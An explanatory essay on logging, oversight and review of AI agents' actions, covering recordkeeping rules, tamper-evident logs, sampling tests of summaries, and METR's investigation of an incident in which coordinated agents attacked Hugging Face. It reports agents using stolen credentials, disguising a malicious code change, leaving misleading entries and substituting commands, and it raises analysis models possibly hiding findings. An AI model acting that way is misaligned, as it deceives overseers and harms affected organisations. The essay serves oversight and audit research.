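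*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a later post by FINRA executive Ruppert, describes six types of agent that firms are exploring, including some that execute trades, and expressly creates no new requirements. Law firms read more into the report. DLA Piper (2025) concludes that FINRA expects at least some human oversight or modified quality checks when firms use AI for supervision. Snell & Wilmer advises that when an AI system responds to a security threat by itself, the firm must make sure the system's actions are logged, supervised and reversible. The advice is sensible, but FINRA only makes suggestions about agents, and the binding obligations come from the older rules.

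| Regime | Minimum time to keep the record | Who has to look at it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Six months | The deployer must monitor the system, with no set amount of log reading |
| US drug manufacturing | One year after the batch expires | The quality unit, before release |
| US securities firms | Three or six years for most records | Supervisors, according to risk |

### Does keeping the log count as oversight?

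A company might argue that storing a complete log is all the oversight it can reasonably provide, and that it needs to read the log only when it has a reason to. The log of one night's work would take the shop's owner ten hours to read, and nobody hires a reader for that. Article 12 requires only that the system can record events, and the MHRA doesn't expect companies to do routine forensic checks of their data. With a full log, an auditor or investigator can examine any run later.

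But the same laws make oversight a separate duty. A deployer that stored perfect logs but assigned nobody competent to supervise the system would meet one requirement of Article 26 and violate another. FINRA's rule about opening messages is based on a similar distinction. An unread log also can't prevent anything, and it becomes less useful over time, as the four consequential actions show.

| Action | If the owner reads the entry next morning | If the owner reads it after a complaint three months later |
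|---|---|---|
| 212, disabled tests | A programmer can repair the fault before the switch | Customers may have found the fault |
| 305, deleted backups | The old database still exists | The old database may be gone as well |
| 431, records sent out | The company can delete them before using them | The company may have passed them on |
| 588, shorter retention | The owner can restore the setting before the next clean-up | The system has erased records that the shop meant to keep |

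The reply is stronger than the argument, though it doesn't show that anyone must read everything. An unread log still limits damage. If the shop is in the EU, it generally has 72 hours after learning of a leak to tell the data protection regulator, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The shop can use the log to identify the affected customers, but the 72 hours don't begin until somebody notices the leak.

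### Should the company keep the summary too?

The owner accepts or rejects the migration based on a one-page report. If the migration later turns out badly, the log records what the agent did, but the report is the only record of what the owner knew. Whoever designed the report would be mostly at fault if it had left out action 431, but the owner would bear more of the blame if the action had been on its second line.

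None of these regimes seems to have a rule for summaries of agent runs, but some existing rules cover similar records. The FDA treats an email that authorises a batch's release as an official record, and forbids recording data on scrap paper that is thrown away once the data are copied. In a securities firm, a summary of the firm's business sent between employees is probably a communication that the firm must keep. It is less clear whether the firm must keep a summary that appears on a supervisor's screen and then vanishes. Archive Intel's *What FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Means for AI and Recordkeeping* calls keeping AI-written meeting notes a top priority, though the company appears to sell archiving and so has a commercial interest in firms keeping them.

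The AI Act requires logs to name the people who verified a system's results only if the system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are also not enough for other high-risk work, because many serious failures come from how people delegate to a system, supervise it and correct it.

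The shop should keep the exact report that the owner saw, the version of the model and filter that produced it, and the owner's decision. A summary generated again later may not match the original, because a language model may word it differently and a software update may have changed what the display shows. Storing the report takes little space, since a page of text is only a few kilobytes. The main objection concerns privacy, because a record of which entries the reviewer opened, and for how long, would amount to surveillance if the reviewer were an employee. The report and the decision are enough to settle most disputes.

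Keeping a summary does not justify discarding the log. The MHRA warns that summary reports may lack critical supporting data, and it tells companies to examine how another company protects its data before relying on that company's summary.

### Storage, personal data and access

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank would find it impractically expensive to log every model call, reasoning step and tool call. The cost depends on what the software stores. At 1,000 tokens per action, the overnight run takes up about 2.4 megabytes. A year of such runs by ten agents would fill about nine gigabytes. At a typical cloud storage price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing them would cost 18 cents a month.

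Software may instead save everything that the model rereads before each action. If that averages 100,000 tokens, the log is 100 times larger. For a bank with 100,000 such runs a day and a six-year retention period, the monthly bill would eventually reach about $10,500 with the compact log and $1.05 million with the larger one. Storing each piece of text once and referring back to it would remove most of the difference. Indexing the logs for quick searches adds to the cost. Even so, cost is a weak reason to leave actions out of a log, though it does justify removing repeated text.

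Personal data is a harder problem. A full entry for action 431 contains the customers' names, addresses and phone numbers, so the log becomes a second copy of the data that may be kept longer than the first. EU data protection law requires the shop to keep personal data no longer than necessary, and in many cases to delete it when a customer asks. That seems impossible if nobody can change the log.

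One solution is to keep the customers' data out of the permanent entry. The entry would record the destination, the number of customers, the kinds of data and a reference to the contents. The software would store the contents elsewhere, encrypted with a different key for each customer. Deleting a customer's key would make that person's data unreadable and leave the log intact, but an investigator could no longer check exactly what the agent sent about that customer. Srikumar and Nguyen want decisions of this kind, including who may read a log and for how long, built into a shared log format from the start.

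People whose data is in the log also have legal rights to information in it. A customer in the EU can ask the shop who received their data, and in a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's highest court held that the answer must normally name the actual recipients. The shop can answer using the entry for action 431. But it can't simply hand over the entry, because it also contains other customers' data, so the software has to be able to find one person's data within a run.

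The AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role, but not a right to the log. A rejected job applicant might not ask for an explanation until months later. By then, a deployer that kept its logs for only the six-month minimum might have no records left to explain the decision.

### What makes a log trustworthy

A log is good evidence only if nobody with a reason to change it could have done so unnoticed. That takes three things.

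The software must write the log where the agent can't reach it. If the agent runs commands from an account that can also write to the log file, a single command could alter the record of the whole night. The scaffold should send each entry at once to storage that this account can't open. It should record each command before running it and the result afterwards, so that a crash halfway through still leaves a record. The FDA similarly wants laboratory instruments to save data after each step instead of at the end of a series. It also recommends that whoever administers a system be independent of those responsible for its records, so the employee who answers for the shop's agent shouldn't be able to delete its logs.

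The entries must also be numbered and in order. Drug makers use bound notebooks with numbered pages so that a missing page is obvious, and a log that jumps from 430 to 432 likewise shows that an entry is missing. When an agent works on several computers, their clocks have to agree. Otherwise the log might show that the agent deleted the old backups after the copying finished, when it actually deleted them before.

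Finally, later changes must be impossible or at least detectable. Some storage systems refuse to overwrite anything until a set date. Another method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the one before it:

*fingerprint of entry n = hash(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)*

If someone rewrites entry 431, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do any of those after it. But a person who controls the whole log can recalculate all 170 fingerprints from 431 to 600 in well under a second. Deleting the last 13 entries, including the change to data retention at 588, would leave a chain that looks intact and ends at entry 587. The shop therefore needs to regularly send the latest fingerprint and entry number to someone else, such as its accountant or a separate storage company. Anyone can then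 check the log against that copy.

Article 12 does not require such safeguards, so a log that the agent could edit might still meet its wording. Even a perfect chain proves only that nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them. Entries could still be false or missing, as METR's finding of substituted commands shows. To check for this, the owner needs a record kept by whoever received the agent's requests. The address-checking company's list of the requests it received would show whether action 431 was the only one.

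## Testing a summary for what it left out

If nobody could have altered the log, the owner can use it to test the report for omissions, which checking the report's claims one by one does not reveal. The owner can read a random sample of the actions the report left out, plant known errors to see whether the report mentions them, and compare two summaries made independently.

### A random sample of the unflagged actions

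Lawyers have long used random samples in this way. In a large American lawsuit, each side has to hand over the documents relevant to the case, and software often ranks millions of emails and files so that people read only those most likely to be relevant. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, define elusion as the share of relevant documents among those that nobody reviewed. An elusion test estimates this share from a random sample of the unreviewed documents. According to ACEDS, a professional association in this field, the test is popular partly because relevant documents are often so rare that a sample of the whole collection would contain very few.

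Suppose the filter highlights 16 actions from the overnight run, and the owner reads 60 of the other 584 and finds nothing wrong. If a share *p* of the unflagged actions is bad, the chance that *n* random picks miss them all is

*chance of a clean sample = (1 − p)ⁿ*

If a fraction *p* of the unflagged actions are bad, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all good falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. An owner who reads 60 at random and finds none bad can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the unflagged actions are bad. The table gives exact figures for 584 unflagged actions, assuming the owner recognises every bad action they read.

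| Unflagged actions read, all harmless | Bad actions that could still remain | Chance of catching a single bad action | Reading time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 127 (22%) | 2% | 6 minutes |
| 60 | 26 (4.5%) | 10% | 30 minutes |
| 200 | 7 (1.2%) | 34% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 555 | 0 | 95% | 4 hours 38 minutes |

Checking a sample of 60 actions takes the whole half hour, and even if all 60 are fine, there could still be 26 bad actions among the rest. If there is only one, the sample will miss it nine times in ten. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the owner would have to read almost everything. The test is therefore good for measuring how often the filter fails, but it would probably miss the one request that sent out customer records.

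The result also leaves the filter's recall almost unknown. If two of the flagged actions were consequential, they could be the only two in the run or two of as many as 28, so recall could be anywhere from 7% to 100%.

Quoting a margin of error doesn't help. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) complains that "±5% at a 95% confidence level" is just a roundabout way of describing a random sample of 385 documents, and that ±2% means about 2,400. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes the legal industry's "odd fixation" on 2,399, which comes from the same calculation. That sample would be four times the size of the shop's entire run. Even a margin of two percentage points would be about 12 of the 584 actions, three times the number of consequential actions that night.

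The owner can get a tighter estimate by pooling many nights. Under the split review budget, the owner reads 12 random actions a night, or 1,200 over 100 nights. If all of them are harmless, the share of harmful actions is probably below 0.25%, or about 1.5 actions a night. But this estimate applies only to nights like those sampled, so it doesn't cover the shop's one-time database migration.

The sample also tests only the set of documents it comes from. In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, Douglas Forrest invents a case with 5 million documents. Reviewers marked 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and left the other 4 million unread. A sample of 2,000 unread documents contains 40 relevant ones, which implies about 80,000 among all the unread documents. The review therefore seems to have found 250,000 of 330,000 relevant documents, or 76%. Forrest then samples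 the documents that reviewers did read and finds that 10% of those marked relevant were irrelevant, and 40% of those marked irrelevant were relevant. The corrected figure is 225,000 of 605,000, or 37%.

Forrest works for an e-discovery company and advises plaintiffs' lawyers, who benefit when courts demand stricter tests of what defendants hand over, but he also cites real cases. In a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, an elusion sample of the unread documents put a review's recall at 100%. An expert then read a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how the reviewers had marked each document, and recall came out at 64%. The reviewers had seen the missing documents and marked them wrongly, so none were in the unread pile.

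The owner could make the same mistake by opening action 431, seeing that the address-checking company is on the approved list, and moving on. The report could also describe the action too mildly, for example as "Checked customer addresses". An elusion test would miss both errors because it samples only the unflagged actions. A better sample would also include some actions that the report mentions and some that the owner has already cleared. Ideally, a second person would read them without knowing which group each came from, because Forrest points out that reviewers judge differently when they know someone has already dismissed everything in front of them.

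Repeating the test until a sample comes up clean also invalidates it. If 26 of the unflagged actions are bad, one sample of 60 has a 5.6% chance of containing none of them, but the chance that at least one of ten samples contains none is about 44%. Lewis and colleagues show that a common stopping rule has a similar bias. Suppose reviewers want to find half of the relevant documents, and they stop once they have found five of ten relevant documents chosen at random beforehand. On average, they will have found only about 45% of all the relevant documents. The shop should choose its sample size in advance and treat a bad action in the sample as a reason to read more, even if a second sample is clean.

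### Planted errors

In the second test, the tester inserts a harmful action into a copy of an old log, runs the usual software on the copy, and checks whether the action appears in the report. This measures recall directly, because the tester knows the report should include that action.

Each copy should contain only one or two planted actions, because a log with 20 serious incidents is easier to summarize correctly than a normal one. Suppose the shop makes 20 copies with one planted action in each, and the reports mention 18 of them. The estimated recall is 90%, but with so few trials, the 95% confidence interval is 68% to 99%. Even if the reports mentioned all 20, that would be consistent with a true miss rate of one in seven.

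The result also helps estimate how much a real report leaves out. If reports mention half of the planted actions, and the real report on the migration lists two consequential actions, the best guess is that the run had four. If the estimate of one half comes from ten mentions in 20 trials, the plausible total is roughly three to seven.

The shop learns more if it plants several kinds of action and scores them separately. A summarizer might report every deleted folder but hardly any changed settings, and an average score would hide the difference. The test also needs a strict rule for what counts as a mention, such as requiring the summary to give both the action's number and what the action did. If a language model does the scoring, it might be as lenient as the models that judged agents' claims about their work.

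Testing a summary with planted actions assumes that they are about as hard to notice as real ones. A deletion that someone pastes into a log may stand out, because the agent's surrounding commentary doesn't mention it and later actions may use the files it supposedly deleted. The summarizer would then get credit for catching something easier to notice than a real deletion. Like the canaries used to test human reviewers, planted actions also cover only errors that somebody has imagined, so real incidents that surprised people are better test material.

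*How good are slop-vestigators* describes a similar test with real errors. Researchers had published a report, along with the logs, on an obscure German wiki that a group of OpenAI's agents had been using as a message board. The test's makers extracted 40 findings from the report and dropped two that the logs could not have revealed. They then asked each of twelve AI models to write reports of up to 3,000 words explaining, from the logs, what had happened and why. Coverage of the 38 remaining findings counted for 70% of the score, and the quality of the opening summary for the other 30%.

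Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, 51.5%, although a weaker model took over in most of its longer runs. The scoring gave no credit for vague partial matches, so this score doesn't mean that it missed half the findings. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% with ten minutes and 48.6% with two hours.

GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, scored only 38.4%. When the researchers retested some of the models and asked for a 5,000-word report, Astra's coverage of the findings rose by six percentage points, and no other model's rose by more than three. Astra had therefore found some of the missing results but left them out of its shorter report. Someone reading only that report could not have told whether Astra had omitted the findings or failed to find them.

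The length limit resulted from an unnoticed omission. The researchers had asked an agent to count the words of prose in the human report, but it stopped at the end of a section called "Key Facts". They used its count of about 2,500 words as a guide and later realised that the report had about 5,000.

The test has two other weaknesses. A language model did most of the scoring, and the researchers could see its scores when they assigned their own to check it. The list of findings also comes from human investigators, so the model being tested gets no credit for reporting something they missed.

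### Two independent summaries

Reviewers can compare two summaries without knowing the right answer. Two models each read the full log, without seeing each other's work or the agent's self-report, and list the numbers of the actions they consider important. Software compares the numbers, so differences in wording don't matter. If an action appears on only one list, the owner opens its log entry.

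The overlap also gives a rough estimate of what both models missed. Ecologists count fish in a lake by a similar method. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch are marked. For summaries, the formula is

*estimated total = (length of list A × length of list B) / number of actions on both*

Suppose one model lists actions 212, 431 and 588 as important, and a second model lists 212, 305 and 431. Two actions are on both lists, so the estimated total number of important actions is 3 × 3 / 2, or 4.5. Together the lists contain four different actions, so they probably cover most of the important ones.

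Now suppose both models list only 212 and 431. The estimate is 2 × 2 / 2, or 2, which suggests that nothing is missing, but both models have left out the deleted backups and the shorter retention period. The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make an action more likely to be on the other. Obvious actions tend to be on both, so the estimate is usually too low. If the summaries disagree, the owner has a specific entry to check, but agreement is weak evidence that they are complete.

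In the wiki test, several of the 38 findings concerned where the agents had come from. OpenAI's models were much less likely than others to suggest that an AI company had been running the agents. To check whether models were protecting their own company, the researchers made a second version of the logs, replacing "OpenAI" and "GPT" with "Anthropic" and "Claude" throughout. OpenAI's models still did worse than the others, and the researchers found no statistically significant sign of such protection. Whatever the cause, two summaries by OpenAI models would probably have agreed with each other while leaving out the same thing.

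### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident in the summer of 2026 shows how hard it is to test a summary when nobody can read the record behind it. Agents that were meant to work separately had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits to find out what the agents had done and why.

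The two main sources were a collection of more than 70,000 messages and files, pieced together from 1.2 million entries, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them several million tokens long. Even at a million tokens each, the transcripts would take one person 65,000 hours to read, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading, often in teams in which some agents managed others. In a typical sweep, the model searched every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. It picked out the relevant entries, explained each one, and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote up its conclusions. The three people read these documents and some passages from the transcripts, most of which the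 agents had chosen. METR estimates that the analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

This was a layered report like the ones designed for the shop, but even its upper layers were too long to read. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. At 500 words a page, that would take about 33 hours to read, or four of the six days. METR says the documents were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. It lists twelve sweeps of the full set of transcripts and says the investigators had no time to use much of the analysis from three of them.

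### What the analysis agents got wrong

METR's account describes several errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a chart. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. An agent that searched all the transcripts for anything interesting found some useful examples, but many of its claims did not hold up when checked.

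The hardest mistake to notice would be one of tone. One of the agents under investigation had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private code repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. Comparing the two accounts would have revealed the disagreement, but the second was further from the truth.

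METR saw no sign that either analysis agent was lying. It expects that it missed some errors, and thinks a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the ones it found.

The investigators had better evidence for their estimates of when actions happened. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the agents estimated them from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. To test this method, the investigators hid known times one by one and compared them with the estimates. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. METR cautions that known times tend to cluster together, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy over long stretches without any. The hidden times were easier to estimate than some of the real missing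 ones, just as planted errors were easier than some real cases.

### A hundred messages

The most valuable check on the investigation tested whether the data were complete, which needed checking before the analysis. During the second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in the set. A more thorough search by OpenAI traced six. OpenAI then repeated the test with 2,000 messages and estimated that the set contained about 30% of the agents' activity.

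OpenAI responded by supplying 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. The investigators drew another 100 messages, and this time an analysis agent traced 93 to the exact action that had written them. It linked six more to an agent in the set without finding the action, and it failed on one. (The detailed breakdown that METR published adds up to 101 messages, so one of its counts must be wrong.)

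METR concluded that its transcripts came from agents responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. If one message in a sample of 100 could not be traced, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 94.6% to almost 100%, so the sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so METR estimated that they contained a bit over 90% of the activity. This is consistent with a separate calculation that put the losses from one cause at 3% to 4%.

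This is an elusion test applied to the record instead of the report. It suited the purpose because the question was about a rate, and a hundred messages were enough to tell 30% from 95%. But the test covered only the main message board, and agents had also communicated elsewhere. Nor could it show whether the thousand pages of analysis had left out something in the transcripts. Cotra described the check in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who suggested that without it the investigators might have missed the scale of the incident.

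### What came out on the last visit

They had already come close to that. They wrote a report after the first visit and a much longer one after the second, in which they still noted that important events might be missing. Greenblatt later wrote that they didn't learn how the agents' projects were structured, or that one agent had coordinated many of the others, until the third visit. They reached a decent understanding of many of these points only on the final day. On the third visit they also found that a small share of the transcripts contained misleading entries, which an earlier sweep for deception had missed.

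Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists five things she initially got wrong. She had expected a few agents but found about 1,200 on the message board. She had thought they wanted the answers to their test, but most of those who joined the attack wanted to know how the test was scored. A summary based on her first assumptions could have been accurate in every sentence and still left out most of what happened.

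Sweeps have the same weakness as fixed questions. In *Digital pantograph*, the novelist Robin Sloan observes that a model asked to read documents and answer questions returns answers to those questions, whereas people who read the documents themselves also come up with new questions. He adds that a sneaky model could report that there was nothing to see. This worried the investigators too, because GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. They don't think it hid anything, but Cotra told Patel that their method was "completely not robust" to a model that did.

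Having people read a random sample would offer some protection against this, because the model would not choose what they saw. The investigators read some random passages, but agents had selected most of what they read. Even a random sample would offer little protection against missing an individual event, as with the shop's 584 unflagged actions.

### Infeasible without AI, and falling behind with it

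METR says that a similar investigation in the time available would have been "completely infeasible" without AI. At 30 seconds per action, the shop's owner could read the whole overnight log in five hours. A summarizer would save the owner time, but METR could not have covered its material without one.

The claim is about six days, but METR has acknowledged that a full investigation of a serious incident could take weeks or months, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports. Ten people working for three months could put in about 5,000 hours, enough to read 100 transcripts of a million tokens each. They would understand those 100 much better than any analysis agent did. But if they picked transcripts at random, they would have only an 8% chance of including any particular agent, such as the one that coordinated the others, so they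 would still need software to help them decide what to read.

Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, is more pessimistic. He thinks the difficulty of understanding such incidents is growing faster than the help better AI provides. The analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they studied, but their work was still often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Each could read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts. He also expects later cases to be harder, since in this one the agents under study reasoned in ordinary language and the investigators had no strong reason to think their AI helpers would sabotage the work.

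The two views are compatible, since METR's compares reviewing with and without AI in one case and Greenblatt's is about a trend. There is less evidence for Greenblatt's view, which rests on one well-placed investigator's judgement after one incident. The wiki test slightly supports it, because the newer GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Opus 5, another recent model, did best.

The investigation also gives a reason to be less pessimistic, because the investigators' understanding improved most when they received a nearly complete set of transcripts, though they used the same AI for the analysis throughout. OpenAI had told them earlier that assembling all the data they wanted would take substantial extra time. A company that kept its agents' logs complete and easy to search could supply such a set on the first day, and a sample of 100 messages could confirm that it was nearly complete.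 That would leave the investigators more time for the thousand pages, though it would not make the pages clearer.

Researchers could test Greenblatt's claim by repeating the wiki exercise with logs from each new generation of agents and the best analysis models of the time. If he is right, the scores should fall even as the analysis models improve.
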